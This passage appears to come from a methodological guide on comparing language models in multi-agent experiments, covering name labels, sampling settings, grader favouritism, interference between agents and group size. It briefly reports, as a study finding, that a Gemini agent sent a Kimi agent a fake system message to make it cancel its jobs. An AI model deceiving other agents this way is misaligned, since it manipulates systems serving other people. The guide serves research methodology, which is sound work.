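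Two language models marked each message for five behaviours, such as assigning a task to another agent or agreeing with one by name. An agent's profile is how often it shows each behaviour. El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. For example, if one agent assigns tasks in 40% of its messages and agrees in 20%, and another does the reverse, their similarity is 0.8.

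The average similarity between agents was 0.56 with neutral names such as Agent-A and 0.77 with real model names (p = 0.001). With real names, all the agents wrote more about specific technologies and did less assigning and agreeing. The models were the same in both conditions, so a team that used real names would have found smaller differences between the models.

It's less clear which part of the label had this effect. The real names replaced both the agent's own name and its neighbours' names, and some included the model's size, as in "GPT-OSS 120B". They also made a broken agent easier to identify. El Kandoussi included an eighth agent, DeepSeek R1, in each mixed chat because the host had withdrawn the model and it could post only error notices. Other agents noted its absence or took over its work about 2.4 times per run with real names and 0.6 times with neutral ones.

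El Kandoussi says the study's strongest result is that agents were less alike in mixed groups than in single-model groups (0.56 against 0.85). But every single-model group was eight copies of LLaMA 3.3 70B, and copies of another model might have varied more. Only the mixed groups contained the broken agent, so some of the variety may have come from agents reacting to it. With the same number of runs (21), El Kandoussi could have tested each of the seven models in three single-model groups, with a broken agent in every group.

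Mixing models didn't guarantee variety either. When the same mixed group received an empty prompt, similarity rose to 0.89.

### Crossing the name with the model

Researchers can test whether other agents react to a model's name or to its behavior by giving each of two models its own name in some runs and the other's name in the rest.

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, used this design to check a finding about favouritism. They gave five models chances to help or comfort another agent, for instance by giving up places in a shared computing queue. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated agents from their own model family better than others, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok agents worse. In these experiments the label was always true, so the recipients differed in behaviour as well as in name. For example, one Gemini agent that wanted space in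 the queue sent a Kimi agent a fake system message telling it to cancel its jobs, which could make other agents less sympathetic to it.

In a purchasing task, Cassel and colleagues then varied the recipient's true model and the name shown independently. Agents responded almost entirely to the name. Changing it raised the rate of giving from 20.6% to 55.0%, while changing the true model made almost no difference (36.9% against 38.8%).

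Labels can also have very little effect. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models questions such as "name any city in the world". One version rewarded a model for matching another player's answer, and another rewarded it for giving a different answer. Each model answered alone, and the researchers paired the answers afterwards. This let them describe the partner as another language model, an identical copy or another person, while the actual partner was always an independent copy of the model.

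| | Agreement when rewarded for matching | Agreement when rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a copy, described as another language model | 72% | 27% |
| Same partner, described as a copy | 1.7 points higher | 2.0 points lower |
| Same partner, described as a person | 0.9 points higher (not significant) | 1.2 points higher |
| Partner really is a different model | 52% | 8% |

Replacing the partner changed agreement by about 20 points, roughly ten times as much as changing its description. The descriptions did change the models' written reasoning, which referred to copies or people as expected. A team that studied only the reasoning might have concluded that the description mattered a lot.

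The effect of a label can also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of different models play a 20-round public goods game, contributing up to 10 points per round. They told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves. When both players were instructed to prioritise collective welfare, Qwen3 contributed 2.8 points less per round if told it was playing itself, and GPT-4o contributed 2.3 less. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasoning. The differences shrank to 0.1 and 0.5 points. They made these changes together, so it's unclear which one mattered. The repetition may have contributed, since Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes commented on the constant reminders, once noting that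 it had received its seventh.

These results don't establish how large a label effect to expect in a new experiment. The game also matters. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents typically defected in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, but they cooperated more when researchers described the other player as more similar to them.

### Hiding identities affects models differently

Even neutral names can change a comparison between models, because they remove information about identity. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *To Mask or to Mirror*, using human identities instead of model names. They had 748 people discuss a survival problem in groups of four and elect a leader. In some groups, people saw each other's names and pronouns, while in others they saw only animal aliases such as "Bear". The researchers then gave models the participants' profiles and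 discussion transcripts, and had the models repeat the elections.

With identities visible, the leaders people elected scored on average 14.5% below the best member of their group. Gemini reproduced this gap, and it chose the same leader as the human group 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Claude's gap was only 2%. When aliases hid the identities, Claude chose worse leaders, and the share of men among them rose from 57% to 73%. For Gemini, that share hardly changed (61% to 58%).

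The two conditions used different human groups, and Claude's 16-point rise is a little over two standard errors, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, a study that used only aliases would have missed most of the difference between Claude and Gemini. Qian and colleagues suggest that Claude used the visible identities to correct for bias and could not do so when aliases hid them.

For most comparisons between models, neutral names are still the better default, because real names introduce reputations that aren't part of the experimental design. If the agents will see real names when deployed, researchers should add a second condition that uses real names and pairs every name with every model. After the run, they can also ask a copy of each agent which model it thinks each of the others is, because a false name can't have its intended effect if the agents don't believe it.

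### Settings that come with a model

Even with neutral names, two models rarely run under the same conditions. For example, setting the same temperature for both doesn't make them equally random. A temperature of *T* raises the ratio between the probabilities of any two words to the power 1/*T*. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, model A chooses "accept" over "refuse" 90% of the time and model B 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises A's ratio from 9 to 81, so A accepts about 99% of the time, but it raises B's ratio only from 1.5 to 2.25, so B accepts about 69% of the time.

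Ballestero and colleagues reran their experiment at the lowest and highest temperatures that each model allowed. Copies of a model agreed more often at the lowest temperature in every version of the task, and less often at the highest. The researchers left out three models whose output became unintelligible at the extremes and two that did not allow such settings.

Asking a model to reason can affect results as much as changing its temperature setting. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to "think thoroughly" when rewarding them for matching or differing, but not when letting them answer freely. Adding the request to the free version lowered agreement between copies from 57% to 45%. The original comparison therefore understated how much models respond to a reward for matching and overstated how much they respond to a reward for differing.

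The software around a model can even reverse a ranking. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in several agent programs and scored how far the finished work fell short of what the user wanted, so higher scores are worse. MiniMax-M3 did better than the weaker MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenCode (14.8 versus 25.4) but worse in OpenClaw (51.1 versus 38.5). A team that used only one of these programs would have reported its result as a difference between the models.

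When a model refuses or fails to respond on some turns, its measured behavior depends on whether those turns are counted. Suppose model A refuses 40 of its 100 turns as the strategist and commits 6 aggressive acts in the other 60, while model B takes all 100 turns and commits 10. A's rate is 6 acts per 100 turns if refused turns are counted and 10 if they are not, while B's is 10 either way. Both ways of counting are useful, but a paper that drops refusals without reporting them gives only the rate that excludes them. In El Kandoussi's baseline runs, server errors left Kimi K2 with 124 messages instead of the expected 231. El Kandoussi repeated the main analyses without Kimi K2 and found nearly the same similarities.

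A model's speed matters when agents act whenever they are ready. If model A takes 2 seconds per action and model B takes 6, A gets 1,800 actions an hour and B gets 600. If both steal once per hundred actions, A steals 18 times an hour and B steals 6 times. Dividing thefts by actions corrects for this difference, but it doesn't remove A's advantage in reaching free resources first.

| Setting | How it can bias a comparison | Remedy |
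|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One model looks more erratic, or its copies more alike | Test each model at two or more temperatures |
| Reasoning | A model that reasons before acting looks more strategic | Cross reasoning on and off where models allow it |
| Tool format | Failed tool calls look like passivity or poor teamwork | Test every model with each format; count failed calls separately |
| Context limit | A model that loses early messages looks forgetful or disloyal | Keep histories within the smallest limit, or give all agents the same summaries |
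| Refusals | Refused turns look peaceful, or disappear from the data | Report refusals separately, and give rates per turn offered and per turn taken |
| Errors and unreadable answers | A model seems quiet, or only its easier cases remain | Retry under one rule for all models; fix exclusions in advance |
| Version changes | The same name refers to different models in early and late runs | Request dated versions, and alternate the models over the same days |
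| Speed | A fast model gets more turns and first choice of resources | Give agents equal turns, or vary the delay for each model |

Version changes are the hardest of these to notice afterwards, because a company can update the model behind a name without changing the name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact identifier of each model used, most of them with a date. Other researchers can use these identifiers to rerun the same versions, but only while the companies keep them available. Two of Ballestero and colleagues' 16 models were no longer available by the time of the follow-up experiments.

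### The same settings or each company's defaults?

Researchers can give every model the same settings to test whether the trained models behave differently under those conditions. If they want to see what a customer would get from each product as it comes, they can use the defaults that each company recommends. A difference in temperature is then part of the result rather than a confound.

Ballestero and colleagues used default or recommended temperatures, and Roytburg and Ippolito also used separate settings for each model in their social network. Qian and colleagues used one temperature and one set of prompts for every model. Chae and colleagues wanted to run every model at the same temperature with a high level of reasoning, but some models didn't support both, so they left unsupported settings at their defaults. Such mixtures are often unavoidable, but they make it harder to describe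 what the comparison measures, so a paper should list each model's settings.

A prompt that researchers developed with one model can also put other models at a disadvantage, even if they all receive the same text. If a team spends a week adjusting the tool instructions until model A stops making mistakes, giving every model the same settings means giving them settings tuned for A. The team could instead adjust the instructions for each model separately, making the same number of attempts for each, on practice tasks that aren't part of the experiment.

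When the budget allows, it's best to run the experiment both with identical settings and with each model's defaults. If model B is more aggressive than model A in both versions, the choice of settings doesn't matter much. If the order changes, the effect of the settings depends on the model, and a claim about either model has to include the settings.

### Does the grader have favourites?

Many experiments use a language model to grade what the agents did. If the grader and some of the agents are models from the same company, the grader may favour those agents. High marks alone don't show this, because the agents may deserve them, but experimenters can check by comparing the marks that different graders give to the same work.

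*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this makes. Four older open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) each graded every pair of answers by choosing the better one. Models graded answers from others in their family, but never their own. An answer gets 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie.

Qwen and Yi graders each favoured their own family's answers by 0.076 compared with graders from the other three families. Qwen graders gave Qwen answers an average of 0.620, while the other three families' graders gave them 0.544. For Yi answers, the averages were 0.497 from Yi graders and 0.421 from the other three families' graders. Comparing the scores graders gave their own family with those they gave other families makes Qwen look very biased and Yi fair, because it ignores the fact that Qwen's answers were better. On that measure, Qwen graders show a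 gap of 0.160 (0.620 against 0.460), and Yi graders show almost none (0.497 against 0.501).

As in EO-Agents, favouritism is an interaction between the grader and the graded model, and only the second comparison isolates it. After correction, favouritism was between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points for all four families.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. The researchers measured

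favouritism = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the answer's own model

On average, graders placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other graders did. This gap ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 was close to the largest possible, because the other graders already ranked its answers second on average.

The graders showed favouritism even when the names were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names for 200 of the questions, favouritism fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The graders must therefore have been responding to something in the answers, such as style, format or a shared idea of what a good answer contains.

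Chae and colleagues tested for favouritism when there is no style to recognise. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then graded each other's choices on a seven-point scale. Without labels, favouritism disappeared once the analysis allowed for how good the choices were and how strict each grader was. This result depends partly on leaving out two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks. With all ten included, favouritism was 0.18 points in one analysis but not significant in another that let it vary between graders.

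In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues varied each selection's true source and its label independently, with the label reading either "your own selection" or "another language model". Calling a selection the grader's own raised its score by 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. The true source made a difference of only 0.02, largely because the researchers had paired selections that the same grader had scored alike without labels.

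The two studies suggest that graders can favour their own models because the writing is familiar or because they are told that the work is theirs. Awuni and colleagues found some support for the first explanation. Text from a grader's own model family was more predictable to the grader, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although better answers may also be more predictable.

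Not every model favours its own family when grading, however. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama graders favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but Qwen was 2.8 points harder on its own family. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction and need to measure favouritism in the graders they use.

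### Masked and mixed panels

A masked panel grades transcripts without knowing which model wrote what. Researchers replace the names and remove remarks such as "as an AI made by Google". To hide style as well, they can have a model outside the experiment rewrite every message in the same plain style, as Chae and colleagues did with research proposals in a follow-up. Rewriting may remove the behaviour being graded when that behaviour depends on wording, as an insult does.

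A mixed panel uses graders from several companies, and every grader scores every transcript. Including one grader from each family in the experiment spreads favouritism across the families, but the favouritism cancels out only if all the graders favour their own family equally. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the graders favoured their own by different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol had a slightly better average rank than Claude Sonnet 5 (4.30 against 4.39), but without each model's grades for itself, the averages would be about 4.67 and 4.47, putting Claude Sonnet 5 ahead.

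It's therefore safer to choose graders from companies with no model in the experiment, or to leave out grades that models give to others in their own family. Leaving out those grades means each model has a slightly different panel, so the analysis has to correct for strict and lenient graders. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) repeated its analysis without same-family grades, and none of the 12 effects changed direction.

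The order of the answers can also affect which one a grader picks. When Awuni and colleagues showed the same two answers in reverse order, the graders changed their choice 55% of the time, so each pair needs grading in both orders.

Graders from different companies can still make the same mistake. El Kandoussi used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which took part in the chats, and counted a behaviour only if both graders marked it. The graders agreed well, but their agreement could not have revealed an error they shared. A person who checked 609 messages found that the graders had marked messages addressed to everyone in the chat as responses to the broken agent, and El Kandoussi had to filter these out with a fixed rule.

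Most of these measurements rate the quality of answers, and such ratings can depend a lot on taste. Taste matters less in judging whether an agent assigned a task to someone, and not at all in counting thefts or votes recorded in the software's log. For the budget committee, the team could count broken promises by comparing each member's recorded pledges with its votes, and use the panel only to judge threats and insults.

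## How do the other agents change what a model does?

Other agents can still distort a comparison between two models, even with neutral names, matched settings and an impartial grader. An agent that never starts a fight may still retaliate, so its violation count depends partly on which models the other agents use. Statisticians call it **interference** when one participant's outcome depends on the treatment (here, the model) that other participants received.

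### Splitting a gap of 9 points

Suppose researchers run simulated towns and record what percentage of an agent's actions are violations. The figures are invented.

| | Neighbours use A | Neighbours use B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses A | 1% | 3% |
| Agent uses B | 2% | 10% |

A team that runs only single-model towns measures a rate of 1% for A and 10% for B, a gap of 9 points. But the two towns differ in both the agent's own model and its neighbours' models. Switching only one agent from A to B raises its rate by 1 point among A neighbours (from 1% to 2%) and by 7 points among B neighbours (from 3% to 10%).

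The neighbours account for the rest, but their share depends on the order of the changes. Switching the agent and then its neighbours raises the rate from 1% to 2% to 10%, which attributes 1 point to the agent's own model and 8 to the neighbours. Switching the neighbours first raises it from 1% to 3% to 10%, which attributes 7 points to the agent's own model and 2 to the neighbours. Neither split is more correct, because B reacts to B neighbours much more strongly than A does, so it's best to report all four rates.

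The relevant difference depends on the decision. Someone who replaces one agent in a town of A agents with a B agent should expect the new agent's rate to be 1 point higher than the old one's, while someone who replaces every agent should expect a 9-point rise. The fall in Grok's violation rate in Emergence World's mixed town may be a neighbour effect of this kind, although the personas changed too.

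### Replacing one agent

Researchers can fill in the table by starting with a single-model population and switching one agent to the other model, keeping every persona and seat the same. They then do the reverse in a population of the other model, and rotate which agent they switch.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) made replacements like this with models from five companies. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, there is a known probability that a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings. Splitting the 120 units equally would take 20 units from each player, or 2 per round.

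Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, while groups of six Qwen3-235B agents reached it in 2% of games. The agents' contributions differed much less, at about 18 units per Qwen agent and 20 per Gemini agent. Qwen agents typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. The target leaves no margin for this shortfall, so a small difference between agents produced a gap of 98 percentage points between the groups' success rates.

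When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents probably behaved much as they did without it. When the pool needed one more equal share from every agent in the last round, Gemini agents contributed nothing in 0.1% of cases, compared with 92% for Qwen agents. One agent can therefore ruin another's results without changing how the other behaves, so researchers need to record both results and behaviour.

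Models did change their behaviour in other groups. Grok 4.20 usually contributes far more than its share. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents, about half its usual amount. Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also contributed less, mainly because the pool filled up sooner and they stopped contributing.

Comparing scores within a mixed group can also be misleading. Suppose five Gemini agents contribute 20 units each, a Qwen agent contributes 18, and missing the target brings catastrophe 90% of the time. The pool holds 118 units, 2 short of the target, so each Gemini agent keeps 2 units on average and the Qwen agent keeps 2.2. The Qwen agent scores highest in the group, even though its shortfall lowers every agent's average earnings, including its own, by about 18 units. Huynh and colleagues prove that an agent that contributes less than the others in its group always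 earns more than they do on average, unless missing the target makes catastrophe certain.

Each model's agents occupied a fixed block of seats within each condition, and the paper acknowledges that this confounds the mix of models with position. Assigning seats at random in every game would have prevented this.

When researchers replace one agent, the other agents keep the same models, but their behaviour can change. If a B agent insults a neighbour and the neighbour insults it back, the B agent may retaliate. That retaliation counts towards the effect of using B, which is appropriate for predicting what happens when B joins this population. To find out how A and B react to the same provocation, researchers need partners that act identically towards both.

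### Partners that stay the same

Melting Pot, a set of test games that DeepMind released in 2021 for agents trained by trial and error, separates the agents under test (the *focal population*) from the agents they meet (the *background population*). DeepMind trained the background agents beforehand, and the focal agents have not met them in training. Only the focal agents' scores count. The focal agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

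Every candidate meets the same background population, so one candidate can't score higher just because it had easier opponents. But when a scenario has several focal agents, they also meet one another, so a scenario with a single focal agent is the cleanest test of an agent's own model.

Huynh and colleagues also ran a version with one model and five scripted players. Scripts that always contribute the same amount can't react to the model. The table shows each model's average total contribution over 50 games with each kind of partner.

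| Model | Partners always contribute 0 | Partners always contribute 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Contributing nothing was the best choice in both columns, because the group either couldn't reach the target or would reach it without the model. Claude gave less than Gemini when partners were stingy and more when they were generous, so their ranking in a study with only one kind of partner would have depended on which kind it used. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across the games with fixed-amount partners.

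Researchers can also vary the background agents by degrees. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) describes a public goods game in which none, one or two of the ten players are "anchor" agents. The design crosses the number of anchors with three models and two other factors, for a total of 108 sessions. Each condition has only three sessions, but averaging over the other two factors gives 12 sessions for each combination of model and number of anchors.

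Scripted agents make comparisons precise, but they don't retaliate, reconcile or change the subject. A model that does well beside five scripts may do badly beside five agents that respond to it, so it helps to include some backgrounds made up of real models.

### Randomising the mix, then the agents

Epidemiologists face interference because a vaccine can also protect recipients' unvaccinated neighbours. In 2008, Hudgens and Halloran defined the effects that researchers can estimate from a two-stage randomised trial. The first stage assigns each group a level of coverage, and the second decides which members get the vaccine. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial of this kind in Honduras, which randomly assigned each village a "dosage" and then randomly chose households within it.

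With models, the first stage assigns each run a mix, such as nine A agents and one B agent or the reverse. The second stage decides at random which agents get which model. Suppose the rates are those in the table of violations, ignoring the small effect of one unusual agent among ten. The design then gives four kinds of effect:

- The *direct effect* is the difference between B agents and A agents within the same mix. It is 1 point in the mostly-A runs and 7 points in the mostly-B runs.
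- The *spillover effect* is the difference that the mix makes to agents with the same model. Moving from a mostly-A run to a mostly-B run adds 2 points for A agents and 8 points for B agents.
- The *total effect* is the difference between a B agent in a mostly-B run and an A agent in a mostly-A run. It is 9 points, the sum of the direct effect in mostly-B runs (7) and the spillover on A agents (2).
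- The *overall effect* is the difference between the averages of whole populations. These are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1% and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.3%, so the overall effect is 8.2 points.

The Honduran researchers assumed that households could influence each other within a village but not between villages. The equivalent assumption for agents is that they can influence each other within a run but not between runs. This is easy to satisfy, because runs that start fresh and share no memory can't influence each other.

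They also assumed that a household's outcome depends only on its own treatment and the share of treated households in its village, not on which households are treated. This assumption is less safe with agents, because a single B agent in the chair may influence a committee far more than one in an ordinary seat. Random assignment in the second stage averages over these placements, but researchers who suspect that one seat has special influence should also report results separately for runs in which B holds it.

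According to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*, researchers rarely conduct two-stage trials in practice, but with agents, a two-stage design needs only a different assignment table.

### Every model against every other

When agents interact in pairs, researchers can play every model against every other in a round robin. The social relations model, which Kenny and La Voie introduced in 1984 to study behaviour between people, divides each result into four parts:

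y = average + actor + partner + pair

Here *y* is how one agent behaves towards another. The *actor* effect is how a model tends to treat everyone, and the *partner* effect is how everyone tends to treat it. The *pair* effect is whatever is specific to how one model treats another. According to Back and Kenny's *The Social Relations Model* (2010), researchers have also applied the approach to dogs, mice and countries. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) cites this approach as a reason to treat what an agent writes as depending on its particular partner as well as its role description.

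Suppose three models play each other and copies of themselves, and the table gives the row model's aggressive acts towards the column model.

| | Towards A | Towards B | Towards C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

The overall average is 6 acts. Model B commits 8 on average, so its actor effect is +2. It receives 9 on average, so its partner effect is +3. The predicted number of acts when B meets a copy of itself is therefore 6 + 2 + 3 = 11. The actual number is 12, so the pair effect is +1. Roytburg and Ippolito's average H towards gpt-oss resembles a partner effect, because it measures how much attention other agents pay to a model.

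When a model plays only copies of itself, the results combine its actor and partner effects. B commits 12 aggressive acts against copies of itself, and A commits 4 against copies of itself. Half of this gap of 8 comes from B treating others more aggressively, and the other half comes from B drawing more aggression. A and C both commit 4 acts against their own copies, even though C is more aggressive than A towards both A and B, and A draws more aggression from others than C does.

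Leaving out the games between copies of the same model causes a different problem. Model A then averages 4, B averages 6 and C averages 7, which makes C look more aggressive than B. But C has to play B, which provokes every opponent, while B never has to play itself. People can't play against themselves, so studies of people always have this gap in the table. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* works through an example with formulas that allow for it. Applying them to this table without its diagonal puts B back above C, with actor effects of about +1.7 for B and +0.7 for C.

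Kenny also shows that a round robin with few partners exaggerates how much actors differ. In an example with six people, the variance of the estimated actor effects was 1.77. Analysing the same data in groups of four raised it to 2.11. Each person's average includes some pair effects, which cancel out only over many partners. Correcting for this gave an estimate of 1.31 for every group size. Without that correction, a round robin of four models will overstate how much models differ in general.

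Researchers can't separate a pair effect from chance with a single game between two models. If A is unusually hostile to B in one game, that may be a lasting feature of the pairing or just chance. Locke (2016) explains in *Social Relations Model* that telling the two apart requires measuring each pair more than once. With people, this can mean having the same group meet several times, but with models, researchers can repeat the game from a fresh start.

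In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), sixteen models played each other and themselves in 38 games, five times per combination. They also played against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. Nine more advanced models played only against the fixed strategies.

The headline result is a 48-fold difference in cooperation, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But the two models faced different opponents, because of the two, only GPT-5 Nano took part in the round robin. The choice of opponents matters because Claude Opus 4.6 reciprocates. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. Those rates imply about 71% cooperation against opponents that cooperate three quarters of the time, but about 49% against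 opponents that cooperate half the time.

GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time after cooperation and 1.0% after defection, so it would look uncooperative against anyone. The large gap between the two models is therefore real, but its size depends on the opponents. This dependence is a more serious problem for smaller gaps. Affonso reports that Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 30 points less than its more advanced ones, and suggests that cooperation increases with capability. But both Haiku models were in the round robin, while all the advanced ones played only fixed strategies, so opponents may explain part of that gap. Comparing all 25 models on the fixed-strategy games alone would resolve much of this uncertainty.

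Which of two models cooperates more can depend on how their partner behaves. After a partner cooperated, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 14.3%. After a partner defected, Gemini cooperated 0.3% of the time and Llama 22.2%. Comparing how cooperative the two models are therefore makes little sense without specifying the partner.

### Small groups and large ones

A model's behaviour depends on how many neighbours it has as well as which models they are. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had populations of agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gaining points if they match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions.

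With such short memories, an agent can be in only 1,365 states. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate populations far too large to run directly.

GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between the words "White" and "African". Yet groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, rising to 72% for groups of 10, 98% for groups of 100, and practically always for groups of 1,000. An early run of luck can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so a slight tendency in how the model responds to its memories decides the outcome instead.

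This tendency can go against an individual agent's preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The tendency also differs between models. Individual agents had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his" whichever model they used, but populations of 24 tended to settle on "her" with Qwen and Phi and on "his" with GPT-4o and Llama. Tests of individual agents could not have predicted this difference. These are older models and each population used only one model, so the exact thresholds may not apply to current models or mixed groups.

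*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups by asking models to write their strategies in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described hundreds of strategies for a "collective" or "selfish" player and turned them into computer code. The code can play any number of games without calling the model again, which makes it easy to test many mixes of neighbours. However, this method measures the plans a model writes, which may differ from what the model would do in a live conversation.

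The ranking of the models depended on group size. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, groups of four players using Gemini's strategies did well whatever the balance of collective and selfish players. In groups of 64, players using Gemini's strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare even when all of them were collective, while all-collective groups using Claude's or GPT's strategies still did well.

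In another test, players from all three models played together and copied the model and attitude of players who earned more. In the public goods game, welfare settled at 65% of the possible range with groups of four and at 4% with groups of 64. But group size also changed the payoffs. Each unit contributed returned half a unit to the contributor in a group of four and only about 0.03 units in a group of 64, so the contributor's net loss nearly doubled. To separate the effect of group size from the effect of incentives, researchers would have to raise the multiplier from 2 for groups of four to 32 for groups of 64.

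Huynh and colleagues found that population size can also change which model spreads when agents copy higher earners. In a simulated population of six, all in one group, Qwen spread because it contributed least and so earned more than its neighbours. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups, Gemini spread instead when the risk was moderate or high.

### How many models, and which ones?

The evidence is divided on whether mixing different models helps a group produce new ideas. Chen and colleagues' mixed trio of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Claude mostly produced more varied research proposals than three DeepSeek agents. But Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, found no reliable gain from mixing model families. Their agents talked in groups of three without a set topic, usually for 200 rounds. The vocabulary kept growing, but the conversations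 soon stopped moving away from their starting subjects, and separate runs stayed similar to each other.

The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted distinct ideas among finished proposals, while Kong and colleagues measured how far the meaning of a long conversation moved. Three models might suggest different projects when given a topic and still keep returning to the same ideas in an open-ended conversation. Kong and colleagues' negative result is also uncertain, since they ran each condition only three times. They found the same loss of momentum when a single agent kept responding to its own output, so other agents may not be the main cause.

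Researchers can easily mistake the effect of a particular model for an effect of variety. Suppose single-model groups of A, B, C and D produce 2, 4, 6 and 12 good ideas, and a mixed group produces the average of its members' figures, so variety has no effect. If researchers start with A and add B, C and D in turn, they will count 2, 3, 4 and 6 ideas and conclude that variety triples a group's output.

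To avoid this, the team can run every combination: four single models, six pairs, four trios and one group of all four. Each group has 12 agents, split equally among its models. The average is then 6 ideas for each number of models, which correctly shows no effect of variety, because each model supplies a quarter of the agents used for each number of models. Comparing the six pairs with each other shows the effect of which models take part, since the number of models stays the same.

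In Roytburg and Ippolito's social network, several of these things changed together. Each added model brought ten more agents, so the network grew and each model's share of the population shrank. The results also depended on which models were included. Across all runs, an agent's own model explained more of the variance with three models than with two. But without the runs that included gpt-oss, the variance explained fell from 11.7% with two models to 9.3% with three, and without those that included Magistral, it fell from 25.2% to 18.8%. The rise across all runs therefore can't be a general consequence of adding a third model.

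### Agents that die or drop out

In a long simulation, some agents may die, run out of money or stop responding, and this can distort violation rates even if no agent's behaviour changes. Suppose a town has two aggressive agents that commit violations in 10% of their actions, and eight calm ones that do so in 1%. The simulation runs for ten days, and each agent takes 100 actions a day while it is alive.

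| Who dies after the first day | Violations | Actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 280 | 10,000 | 2.8% |
| The two aggressive agents | 100 | 8,200 | 1.2% |
| The eight calm agents | 208 | 2,800 | 7.4% |

The agents behave the same way in all three cases, but the overall rate varies sixfold because long-lived agents contribute more actions to the total. Averaging the ten agents' individual rates gives 2.8% every time, although the rates of agents that died early will be noisy.

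That correction fails if behaviour changes over time. If most towns are violent in the first few days and then calm down, a town whose agents all die on day 4 will have a high rate because it never reached the calm period. Researchers can compare all towns over the same early days, before anyone has died. Comparing only the survivors doesn't help, because a model's aggression may have affected who survived.

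Deaths also change which agents a model interacts with. If a town starts with five A agents and five B agents, and the B agents starve in the first week, the A agents spend the rest of the run among themselves, and their rate moves towards that of a single-model town. An agent that stays but stops working can also affect the others. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, agents took over a broken agent's tasks.

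Standard definitions of direct and spillover effects don't automatically account for agents dying during a run. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*, for example, builds on Hudgens and Halloran's effects but assumes that no participants are lost during the study. Researchers should therefore compare runs by the mix they assigned at the start, regardless of which agents survived, and report survival as a separate outcome. They can also run a second version in which agents can't die. If model B is still more violent than model A in that version, early deaths can't be the reason.

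## How many runs are needed, and how should they be analysed?

Agents in the same run influence each other, so their actions are not independent evidence about their models. Ten agents in a simulated town may take tens of thousands of actions, but many of their violations may follow from one early theft that might not happen in another run. Only repeated runs can show how much the results depend on such accidents, so the number of runs usually matters more than the number of actions in each run.

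### Session effects

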